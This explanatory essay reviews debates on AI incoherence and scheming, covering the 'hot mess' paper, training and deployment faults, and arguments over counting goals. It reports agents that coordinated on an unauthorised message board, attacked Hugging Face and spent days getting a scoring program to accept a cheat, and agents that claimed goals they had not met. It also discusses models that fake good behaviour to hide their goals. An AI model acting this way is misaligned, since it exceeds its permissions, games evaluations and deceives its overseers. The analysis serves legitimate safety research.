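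In software repair, two models can have the same score but different error-incoherence. A model that always passes one test and always fails another scores 50% and has an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each test half the time also scores 50% but has an error-incoherence of 50%. Longer runs are more like the second model, because it is harder to predict which tests they will pass.

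The questions may explain why answers vary more when models reason for longer. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning can justify only a few of the possible answers, while a long chain can justify more. If so, the effect would appear with any model.

Larger reasoning budgets, which let a model reason for longer, slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers lowered it more. With o4-mini, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world can rarely use this method, because it cannot undo its actions and try again.

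### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted how incoherent the errors were better than model size did.

Part of the trend on hard questions may simply reflect the higher accuracy of larger models. Suppose a small model gets a question right in 20% of runs and a larger one in 60%, and both otherwise choose the same wrong option. The average error halves, but the share of it due to variance triples, from 20% to 60%. Higher accuracy cannot explain the result on reasoning length, because accuracy was lower on the questions that needed longer reasoning.

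Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They then ran each network for 2,048 steps from 4,096 different starting points. The final positions of larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster as size increased. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. However, every training example came from an algorithm heading for the same point, so the networks had little opportunity to learn a different goal.

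The idea behind the paper goes back to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 essay in which Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He asked five people to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and machine learning models by intelligence, and six people to rank them by coherence. Within each category, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

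Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. He notes that a clever animal may look incoherent because people understand fewer of its actions. An agent can also become less coherent without becoming less effective. If its abilities grow tenfold while the fraction it applies coherently halves, it can still achieve five times as much.

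### Optimisers as a set of measure zero

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that a rule takes it from its current state (the text so far) to the next. Hägele and colleagues write that systems that optimise a fixed loss are "measure zero in the space of all dynamical systems". A set has measure zero if a random draw has no chance of hitting it, just as a dart has no chance of landing on a line with no width. This claim is the most extreme form of the argument from blind draws, because it makes the functional information of optimisers infinite.

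Hägele and colleagues give no proof and do not specify a probability distribution. The claim also depends on what counts as optimising. For example, suppose a system multiplies a number x by a fixed factor a at every step, where a is equally likely to be anywhere between -2 and 2, and the loss is x². Only a = 0 reaches the minimum in one step, and the probability of drawing exactly 0 is zero. But every factor between -1 and 1 reduces any nonzero loss at each step, and half of all draws fall in that range, so approximate optimisers are common in this family.

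Optimisers become rarer as the number of dimensions grows. If x has 1,000 components, each with its own random factor, the probability that all the factors are between -1 and 1 is 2^-1,000. That is 1,000 bits of functional information, which is finite but too much for blind draws to supply. In the blog post that accompanies the paper, Hägele and colleagues write that the number of constraints often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If so, optimisers could be much rarer than in this example.

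Training can still lead towards a set of measure zero. The number 3 has measure zero among the real numbers, but gradient descent on the loss (w - 3)² moves w towards 3. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so a network has a finite number of possible settings. If random initialisation can produce an optimiser at all, the probability of drawing one is therefore above zero.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), by the LessWrong user RobertM, quotes a similar objection from the model Claude Opus 4.5. The objection is that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both because training does not pick systems at random.

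Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was the point, since nearly every interesting property takes hard work to train into a system. But if the claim applies equally to grammar and to pursuing a goal, it gives no reason to think that pursuing a goal is harder to learn than grammar. Experiments are needed to determine which of them training produces more easily.

### Other criticisms and Sohl-Dickstein's replies

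Much of the dispute was about the word "incoherence". RobertM objected that the technical definition in *The Hot Mess of AI* has little to do with the ordinary meaning, and that the paper's conclusions depend on confusing the two. One of the paper's authors conceded that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The term changed from "incoherence" in the conference abstract to "error-incoherence" in the revised paper.

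RobertM also accused the paper of selective emphasis, because in most experiments coherence stayed the same or increased with size. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the overall result depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three main settings. Those two settings, the survey of opinions and the small networks that imitate an algorithm, are the least like a modern AI agent. His more cautious conclusion, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, has better support.

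Another criticism was that bias does not necessarily reflect an unwanted goal. A model with no knowledge of chemistry may give the same wrong answer every time, which counts as bias. RobertM argued that the smaller networks' errors in the imitation experiment likewise came from a lack of ability rather than any leaning towards another outcome. He concluded that the experiment provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction unclear. He added that patterns in the errors of small models have often continued in much larger ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments.

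RobertM then imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error would come from variance, but he saw no reason to rule out that it would coherently pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein thought this would be a much better situation, because the model's bad behaviour would probably differ between copies and over time. He made an exception for models that developers had directly trained towards a harmful goal.

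The two also disagreed about scheming. RobertM wrote that the paper basically assumes it away. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. This holds only if the tests include situations in which the schemer acts on its goal. RobertM pointed out that a schemer could seem friendly but "incoherent" for as long as anyone was measuring it. Even if the tests included such situations, a schemer that acted on its goal in only one run in a hundred would have an error-incoherence of 99%, as in the last row of the table above.

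RobertM also argued that AI companies are working hard to build systems that reliably solve difficult problems over long periods, and that such systems would be coherent optimisers. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this work reduces total error but does not specifically target bias or variance. He thinks better models will optimise more effectively, and the paper is about what their remaining failures will look like.

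A commenter on RobertM's post raised a different problem: the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses each move with probability one third. If researchers score the moves, that player looks highly variable, even though it pursues one goal as well as anyone can. Scoring the results over many games would avoid this.

Another commenter defended the measure, arguing that a system that is very good at achieving things but has the wrong goal should usually take the best action for that goal, so its failures should be consistent. Widely scattered failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not of this kind. The commenter called the paper extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming, but welcomed having any way to study the question.

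Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that they can calculate bias only where there is a known right answer, such as the correct option or a passed test. In an open-ended version of the questions about AI safety, they could measure how much the answers varied but not how far those answers were from a target. This method is therefore hardest to apply to the behaviour that matters most for accidental agents, which is the pursuit of a hidden goal in an open-ended situation.

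### Consistent mistakes and contradictions

Consistent failure does not require a goal. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs on 200 questions by agents built on four models. An agent was right in 82–87% of cases when it repeated much the same sequence of actions each time, and in 41–65% when it used four or more different sequences.

Hard questions were an exception. In 61 cases, an agent behaved consistently on a question that the models usually got wrong, and the scoring marked 52 of these as incorrect. The scoring compared wording too strictly in some of the 52, but about 70% seem to have been real errors that the agent repeated. By the measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*, such errors would count mostly as bias, though a shared misunderstanding of the question is enough to explain them.

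Deliberately misaligned models can be inconsistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad examples, as in the work on emergent misalignment, and found that they contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly. It also describes cases in which the measure Hägele and colleagues used gives the opposite of the intuitive result.

Agents can also be inconsistent within a single run, which a comparison of final results may miss. *Strained Coherence* (2026) describes coding agents that point out a conflict in their own reasoning and then act without addressing it. An automatic detector designed to find this pattern helped predict which runs would fail, though the paper does not claim that the detector identifies the pattern correctly.

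*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents often claimed to have achieved goals when they had not. One agent said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again whenever someone new addressed it.

### Faults in objectives, instructions and computation

Software faults provide a different kind of evidence, because they show what an unplanned change does to a system that otherwise works.

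One example comes from a 2019 OpenAI project that trained GPT-2, an early language model, using human ratings of its text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues describe a coding mistake that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text people rated worst. They say that reversing the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of a penalty for departing from the original model's language, and the output remained fluent. The raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

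The GPT-2 case is a real example of the mistyped sign in a planning program. A very small change to the code reversed the goal of the whole training process. The resulting model kept producing the same kind of text, which is coherent behaviour in a narrow sense, but GPT-2 was not an agent that could plan how to bring about an outcome.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. According to xAI, a code change had added outdated instructions to the text that Grok received, including instructions not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. A few sentences of instructions take up only a few thousand bits. The fault lasted about 16 hours, and xAI said it was independent of the underlying language model.

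Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models. One misconfiguration sometimes gave high probability to word fragments that should rarely appear, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. A second fault, in the compiler, could exclude the most probable fragment. A third sent some requests to servers set up for longer inputs, which made the answers worse.

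| Fault | What it altered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward sign, OpenAI | The objective in training | Fluent text of the kind that people rated worst |
| Outdated instructions, xAI | The text the model received | Fluent but offensive posts |
| Three infrastructure faults, Anthropic | The computation, or the server that performed it | Lower quality and sometimes garbled output |

The difference has a plausible explanation. Training on a wrong objective pushes the model towards the wrong end at every step, and a model that has learned to follow instructions applies all its abilities to wrong ones too. A fault in the computation produces scattered errors instead. No mechanism turns these into steady progress towards an outcome, so they would redirect the system only if they happened to fall in the right places.

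Three cases cannot establish a rule. The researchers say the reversed reward would usually have produced incoherent text if the penalty had not changed sign too, so even a faulty objective does not always lead to coherent behaviour. The experiments with noisy copies also showed that random changes do not always make a network worse. Still, these cases suggest that the risk depends largely on whether the fault affects the part that determines what the system aims at.

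### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was evaluating AI agents in July 2026 when they jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. On 26 August OpenAI published the results of its investigation, and two independent research organisations also reported on the incident, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

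Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately but communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted several days.

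METR found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. In a post summarising the findings, the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that worked throughout the evaluation, and that they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

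This is much closer to coherent behaviour than fluent text or a harmful answer to a single question is. Hundreds of agents worked towards related ends for days, shared what they learned and persisted when an approach failed. No one had specified the attack, so it counts as an accident in the same sense as unintended results of training do. The agents already had the necessary skills from their training, so the attack did not come from a blind draw.

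The incident seems to be an exception to the finding that errors become more scattered as tasks get longer. Hägele and colleagues expected such exceptions when the training objective itself is badly specified. They split bias into two parts: the model's average departure from its training objective, and that objective's departure from what its developers intended. As models improve, the first part and the variance may both shrink towards zero, while the second part remains. They therefore consider reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended task, more pressing than the pursuit of a goal unrelated to training.

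METR's finding on motive fits this prediction fairly well. Reinforcement learning rewards models for high scores, so an interest in how the scoring works is close to what training favours. The incident is therefore better evidence that training can produce coherent pursuit of a score than that it produces goals unrelated to the reward.

Communication may also have made the agents more consistent. Averaging many answers reduces variance, and a shared message board might have a similar effect by helping agents copy successful approaches and drop failed ones. If so, measurements of agents working alone would underestimate how coherent a group can be. Nobody has tested this explanation on these agents.

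About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong version of the findings, quotes one agent that concluded the activity was malicious and decided not to take part.

The incident is also weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. An attack on another company leads to several investigations, while a user who receives a garbled answer usually asks again. Coherent failures may therefore be overrepresented among reported incidents. But some may also go unreported, because a system that quietly pursued an unwanted goal might attract no attention. To estimate a rate, researchers would need records of all comparable runs, including those in which nothing notable happened.

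The three researchers spent only six days in total at OpenAI for the investigation, and a commenter on LessWrong criticised the company for restricting their access. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that for a thorough inquiry, investigators should be able to run all the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR adds that removing parts of the training data and observing how the behaviour changes could help identify its cause.

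## The argument from counting possible goals, and the replies

To predict the goals of AI systems more capable than today's, some writers count the goals such a system could have and infer that the most numerous kind is the most probable. This is a counting argument, like the claim that random code will never form an agent because so few strings of bits do. People have mostly used counting arguments about goals to raise alarm about AI.

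### The space of possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote an influential essay on the subject in 2008. Gyges quotes and criticises it in *Counting Arguments and AI*. Yudkowsky considers every mind that can be described in a trillion bits or fewer. There are about 2^1,000,000,000,000 such descriptions, so a claim that every mind has some property has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has the property has just as many chances to be true.

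Neither claim describes a typical mind. Suppose only one description in 2^1,000,000 specifies a mind that wants to turn the world into paperclips. That still leaves 2^999,999,000,000 such descriptions, yet no realistic number of random draws would produce one. The existence of such minds refutes the view that any sufficiently intelligent machine must be kind, but it doesn't establish how likely a particular project is to build an unkind one.

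In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them) would do nothing people consider worthwhile, and that it would be unlikely to prefer a diverse civilisation by accident. Gyges takes this as conclusive evidence that the fear of AI rests on imagining that an AI's utility function is drawn at random. But Yudkowsky's claim is conditional, and it could be true even if nobody ever generated a utility function at random.

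A 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares is easier to criticize. In a passage that Gyges also quotes, they write that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". This is a claim about what training typically produces, so the size of the space of minds cannot support it without an argument about training.

### Carlsmith's argument for scheming

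Carlsmith (2023) makes a more detailed argument in *Scheming AIs*, and it is about trained models from the start. He defines a schemer as a model that does well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. Training rewards what a model does within an episode, such as a single task, but a schemer's goal extends beyond the episode. For example, a model might want as many paperclips as possible to exist in ten years. If it does its tasks badly, training will change its weights and perhaps its goal, so its best plan may be to do them well until it is free to act. The same plan would serve almost any other long-term goal.

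In the strict version of the argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can earn it with a very wide range of goals. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the models that earn high reward, so, other things being equal, training should select a schemer. Carlsmith sets out this version without endorsing it.

He puts more trust in a hazy version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason why training would avoid them all. He admits that this is "not especially principled".

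Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, which he calls a rough stab. The estimate is for a model that is somewhat better than human level, understands its own situation and pursues goals coherently. Developers would have trained it by pretraining and human feedback on varied, long, real-world tasks. Because the estimate assumes coherence, the incoherence researchers have measured in current models affects when it applies rather than how high it should be. Carlsmith thinks the risk increases as models become more powerful.

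A probability of 25% corresponds to only two bits, and it did not come from counting goals. If a billion goals led to scheming, one did not, and training was equally likely to pick any of them, the probability of a schemer would be 99.9999999%.

Carlsmith also stresses that a model can be dangerous without scheming. A model whose only goal is reward in the current episode may still fake good behaviour to get it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been closer to this kind of model than to schemers.

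### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. A network that generalises, meaning it does well on new examples, has to compute a fairly specific function. A network that overfits, meaning it fits its training examples but fails on new ones, can do almost anything outside the training set. More functions overfit than generalise, so by the counting argument's logic training should produce a network that overfits, but trained networks usually generalise.

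They illustrate this with an experiment in which a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that give the right answer on all 992 examples is

19,999^(100,000,000 - 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

On average, a function of this kind gets one in 19,999 new sums right. If training were equally likely to pick any of these functions, the chance of the network getting even half the new sums right would be too small for Belrose and Pope's software to calculate. But the network did generalise to new sums.

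Deliberately poisoned networks show that, contrary to one possible reply, networks can represent the bad functions. In an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, which Belrose and Pope cite, such networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50%. Many of them were close in weight space to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope also give reasons why training might disfavour scheming specifically. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, but a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Deep networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. This second point is weaker for current models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. Belrose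 and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

The AI researcher Alex Turner, who had read a draft of their essay, wrote his own version of the objection. He argues that both counting arguments are wrongly based on the number of functions, without regard to how many ways a network can implement each one. He says a better argument would compare the volume of weight settings that lead to scheming with the volume of those that do not. Turner thinks anyone who could do this could probably also make fundamental advances in explaining why networks generalise. He had earlier written two papers in which he counted how often optimal behaviour involves seeking power, and he now considers thousands of hours of that work misdirected.

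Turner concludes that counting possible goals provides almost no evidence that pretraining followed by light training on human feedback will produce schemers. He does not claim that making AI safe is easy, and he leaves out systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. Developers now train many models to carry out long tasks on their own, so his conclusion covers a smaller share of current AI than it did in 2024.

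### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, under which people give every possible outcome the same probability if they have no reason to favour any. But the result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Scheming has a probability of 50% if the only two outcomes are that a model schemes and that it does not, but it becomes almost certain if every possible goal counts as a separate outcome.

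Coins and dice seem to support the principle only because people make them to be fair. Even with a die, one has to count the right outcomes. If every orientation were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on a corner.

Some philosophers keep the principle in a restricted form. Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope cite, applies it only to whatever most fundamentally explains the outcome. This could rescue the argument for scheming if an AI has what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot" and a separate engine that works towards whatever goal the slot contains. The goal would then explain the behaviour, so one could count goals without also counting behaviours, and the parody about overfitting would no longer apply.

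Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a slot. An engine that can serve any goal has to retain a lot of information irrelevant to its current goal, so a specialised network usually needs to store less. In their view, an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and "goal" is a convenient label for the resulting pattern.

They add that even an explicit internal objective may not describe what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for operations and picks the one a trained classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the planner considers more plans, it is more likely to find odd ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, than cunning ways to avoid lawsuits.

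In his reply, Carlsmith agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in this loose sense. But people have explicit goals that explain what they do. Someone books a flight to New York because they want to go there and know that the flight will take them. He thinks an AI that reasons about its goals as people do has goals in a fairly full sense. Belrose later described the attack on goal slots as "an argument in the alternative", needed only by readers who still accept some form of indifference.

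### Carlsmith's reply on overfitting

Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but did not think overfitting settles the matter. He imagined that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, it seems reasonable to think Bob probably had Chinese food. If he was equally likely to choose each restaurant, the probability is 91%.

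We then learn that Bob also went out the week before, in a city with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and that he played golf. Counting the options would have wrongly predicted a cinema. Carlsmith doubts that this should much change our view of where Bob ate, since it shows that he likes golf but isn't evidence about his taste in food. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit shows that training favors some solutions over others, but it may not show which goals training favors.

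He also points out that people cannot avoid this kind of reasoning. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and there is no other evidence, it would be odd to think the probability that a particular resident is the murderer is far from one in 1,000. Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference without explaining why it seems to work here.

An argument from overfitting to scheming needs a property that generalising networks share with non-schemers but not with schemers. Consistent behaviour on old and new examples is not such a property, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Simplicity explains well why networks generalise, but some writers think it favours schemers, since a very simple goal is enough to motivate scheming. Carlsmith finds this argument weak, and he thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires matters more than any advantage of a simpler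 goal.

Carlsmith also points to two arguments in his report that do not treat training as a choice from a fixed set of models. In one, a model acquires a long-term goal during training for ordinary reasons, and starts to scheme once it understands its situation. In the other, training makes the smallest change to a model's goal that maximizes reward. If goals that lead to scheming are common, the nearest goal that maximizes reward may be one of them. The number of goals that lead to scheming still matters in both arguments, but so do the starting point and direction of training.

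### Counting programs instead of goals

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong objects. He wrote that he would never count functions, because such a count is not generally well defined. He prefers to count programs, or whatever else best represents how networks implement functions. He illustrated this count with the coin-toss distribution, in which a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^-ℓ.

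Hubinger applied this to a set of data points that lie on a straight line. Only one line passes through them, while there are countless ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. But many programs draw that same line, because one can add comments or other junk to the shortest of them. When he counted these programs too, the line had the greater weight.

A commenter compared a network to a computer file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. If a table of memorised training answers fills half the file, the other 4 million bits can be anything, so 2^4,000,000 files contain that table. A rule of 8,000 bits that produces the same answers leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so 2^7,992,000 files contain the rule. Far more files contain the rule than the table, so by this count networks should generalise, and the parody fails.

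This is also why counting programs amounts to favouring short ones. A program of ℓ bits leaves n - ℓ bits of an n-bit file free, so it accounts for 2^(n-ℓ) / 2^n = 2^-ℓ of all such files. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* similarly remarks that weighting every program below some maximum length equally gives nearly the same result as weighting by length.

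Hubinger's restatement therefore answers the parody, but it does not yet show that schemers outweigh non-schemers. That depends on the description lengths of their goals as well as the number of goals.

### How a few bits change the answer

If a class contains N goals and each takes L bits to specify, its total weight is

N × 2^-L

Suppose that one goal of 100 bits would make a model behave as its developers intend, and that 2^30 goals, about a billion, would make it scheme. If each of these takes 130 bits, their total weight is 2^30 × 2^-130 = 2^-100, the same as the good goal's. A change of a few bits in either direction makes one outcome much more likely than the other, as the following table shows. The table assumes that training picks goals in proportion to their weight and that these are the only candidates.

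| Length of each scheming goal | Weight of schemers compared with the good goal | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 120 bits | 1,024 times | 99.9% |
| 125 bits | 32 times | 97% |
| 130 bits | Equal | 50% |
| 135 bits | 1/32 | 3% |
| 140 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1% |

In this simple model, Carlsmith's 25% would correspond to a description length of about 131.6 bits and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% to about 140, so their entire disagreement amounts to only about eight bits.

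Nobody has measured any of these description lengths, and the choice of reference machine alone could change them by hundreds of bits. Scherlis and Belrose compared the local volumes of a poisoned image classifier and a normal one, but nobody has made the same comparison between a schemer and a non-schemer.

The relevant description lengths are also conditional on the many concepts a pretrained network already contains. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* compares the single statement "the goal is helpfulness" with a long list in which the goal is aardvarks, an abacus and so on. If a network had 2^17 (131,072) concepts and each took 17 bits to name, the others would outweigh helpfulness by 131,071 to one. But if training on helpful answers shortened the name of helpfulness to one bit and lengthened the others to 18, helpfulness would weigh about as much as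 all the others combined, even though the number of concepts was the same.

A schemer also needs more than a goal, because it has to plan far ahead and keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. The same commenter replies that the argument is about powerful AI, which can do these things anyway, so these abilities add the same description length to a schemer and an honest model. This answers the objection about length, but a schemer still has to use time and computation for deception that an honest model can use for its task. The commenter accepts that this counts against scheming, but thinks the effect may be tiny.

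Belrose rejected the restatement for a different reason. She argued that a weighting that favours short programs is itself a strong assumption, and that no computer can carry out the ideal procedure based on it. She saw no reason why conclusions about that procedure should apply to gradient descent, which works quite differently. Hubinger answered that he used the formula only to expose a mistake in reasoning, much as a proof checker would. He agreed that researchers do not understand the space of weights well enough to do the real count.

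Hubinger preferred to rely on experiments. He and his colleagues had trained models to behave badly when a certain trigger appeared, then given them standard safety training. The bad behaviour and the deceptive reasoning behind it survived in large models but not in small ones. Hubinger regarded this as the best available evidence on whether training removes deception. A critic replied that the researchers had put the deception there on purpose, so the result is little evidence about deception that a model might develop as a means to some other goal. The counting argument is about whether training produces a schemer in the first place, which the experiment did not test.

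### Whether counting still does any work

Once goals are weighted, it is no longer obvious what counting them adds. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000. Almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, but someone who has seen the results can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

The commenter also cites an experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2023. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to make the agent learn to collect it, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes.

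The example shows how training can produce the wrong goal and how little data may be needed to correct it. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because the agent was far too simple to understand that it was in training. A model that did understand this could collect the coin wherever it was and still have a different goal, so more varied episodes would not necessarily reveal or change that goal.

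A defender of counting replied that the name "counting argument" doesn't matter, because under any reasonable weighting of goals, most of the weight falls on goals that differ from what people want. The critic asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out image recognition, or assistants that follow instructions in languages that weren't in their instruction training, since developers wanted these results too and got them.

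### Bertrand's paradox

The dispute resumed in May 2026, when a post on LessWrong compared the choice of weights to a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw a circle and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on it. If someone draws a chord (a straight line from one point of the circle to another) at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle? Three methods of drawing it give three answers:

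- If the two ends are random points on the circle, the probability is 1/3. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the third of the circle between the two remaining corners.
- If the chord crosses a radius at right angles at a random point, the probability is 1/2, because the point has to be in the half nearer the centre.
- If the chord's midpoint is a random point inside the circle, the probability is 1/4. The midpoint has to fall within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

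Each method treats a different quantity as evenly distributed. The post concludes that a "random" choice, including a random choice of goal, has no meaning until one specifies how the draw works. Counting goals also reduces a complicated mind to one simple feature, which can distort proportions, just as some world maps make Greenland look almost as big as Africa. The post still accepts that counting gives some evidence, but the evidence is weaker the further the counting is from how developers train AI.

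In the comments, a defender of counting accepted that there is no single correct distribution over goals. He argued that this hardly matters, because human-friendly goals have very low probability under almost any natural distribution. Raising that probability would require building very specific information into the distribution. As an example, he imagined every possible setting of the weights in an enormous network. Some settings would probably produce a superintelligence, he argued, but only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly.

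Bertrand's own puzzle gives this reply some support. The three methods give different probabilities that a chord is longer than the triangle's side, but all three make it unlikely that a chord is longer than 99.9% of the diameter (about 2.8%, 4.5% and 0.2%). A conclusion can therefore hold under every natural distribution even when the exact probability varies between them.

However, someone who always draws the line through the centre will get a full diameter every time. The post's author made a similar point about animals. Those at least as intelligent as a mouse usually have legs because selection favours legs, even though, he suggested, most of the possible genomes that would produce such intelligence might produce legless blobs of brain. He called the defender's reply a counting argument about counting arguments, since it relies on counting distributions instead of goals.

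The defender did not think counting settles the question either. Using numbers he made up for illustration, he put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in 10^9,999. Pretraining might raise this to around 20% and further training to perhaps 50%, so the final estimate depends almost entirely on the effect of training. Singling out an outcome as improbable as the original one takes about 33,000 bits of information, or four kilobytes. Training data contain far more than that, so the size of the space is not the obstacle. The dispute is over whether the data and rewards contain the right information, and whether training makes it part of the model's goals.

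The two also discussed whether to give a probability at all. The author thought that ignorance this deep might not justify any definite number. The defender described an imaginary bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence does not kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. He argued that anyone who accepts the bet has some probability in mind. The author agreed that his own choice of bets would reveal a rough range, though he would be reluctant to bet at close to even odds.

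### The comparison with creationism

Gyges groups the argument for AI doom with creationist arguments against evolution, such as Hoyle's comparison with a Boeing 747. People who make either argument count a huge number of possibilities, note that very few are of the desired kind (working proteins, or AIs that do not kill everyone), and treat the outcome as if it were drawn at random.

The comparison applies to any argument that infers the probability of a bad outcome directly from the size of the space. Neither evolution nor AI developers choose at random from all the possibilities. Working designs also resemble each other. The human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so getting one from the other is much easier than getting either from scratch. Similarly, developers build new AI systems from earlier ones and train them on data that people produced. Gyges argues that an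 AI could hardly become intelligent this way without absorbing a great deal about human values.

The comparison fails against a defender who grants that training selects, and disputes what it selects for. A protein that doesn't work harms its owner, so natural selection can remove it. Training can remove a bad goal only if the goal leads to worse behaviour during training. A successful schemer behaves well then, so selection has nothing to act on. In terms of odds,

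odds of a schemer after training = odds before × P(good behaviour | schemer) / P(good behaviour | non-schemer)

where "before" means the odds given by the way training tends to build goals, without the evidence of good behaviour. If both kinds of model behave equally well, the last fraction is 1 and good behaviour leaves the odds unchanged. They then depend entirely on how training builds goals, which is the subject that counting was supposed to settle and cannot.

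Knowledge of human values does not remove the difficulty either, because a schemer would need that knowledge as much as an honest model does to give the answers people want. The important difference is whether the model adopts those values as its goal or uses its knowledge of them only as a means.

The defenders can point to evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured humans who had more surviving children, but it produced people with a variety of desires that usually led to children in the past. Belrose and Pope write that selection only has to produce creatures that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. A commenter pointed to South Korea, where women now have 0.78 children each on average. Selection worked well while conditions stayed roughly the same, but with contraception and modern life, people's desires no longer lead to as many children.

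Gyges accepts that an incautious developer could cause a disaster, and that an AI trained on data unrelated to people would be hard to steer towards human values. He argues that disaster is not inevitable, because developers move in small steps from systems they can study and can read a network's internal state directly. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who is certain of doom, but a weaker one to Carlsmith's 25% estimate, which already assumes ordinary training on human data and does not depend on a random draw from all possible minds. Small steps help only if researchers can tell at each one whether the model's goals have changed, and a scheming model would try to hide that from them.
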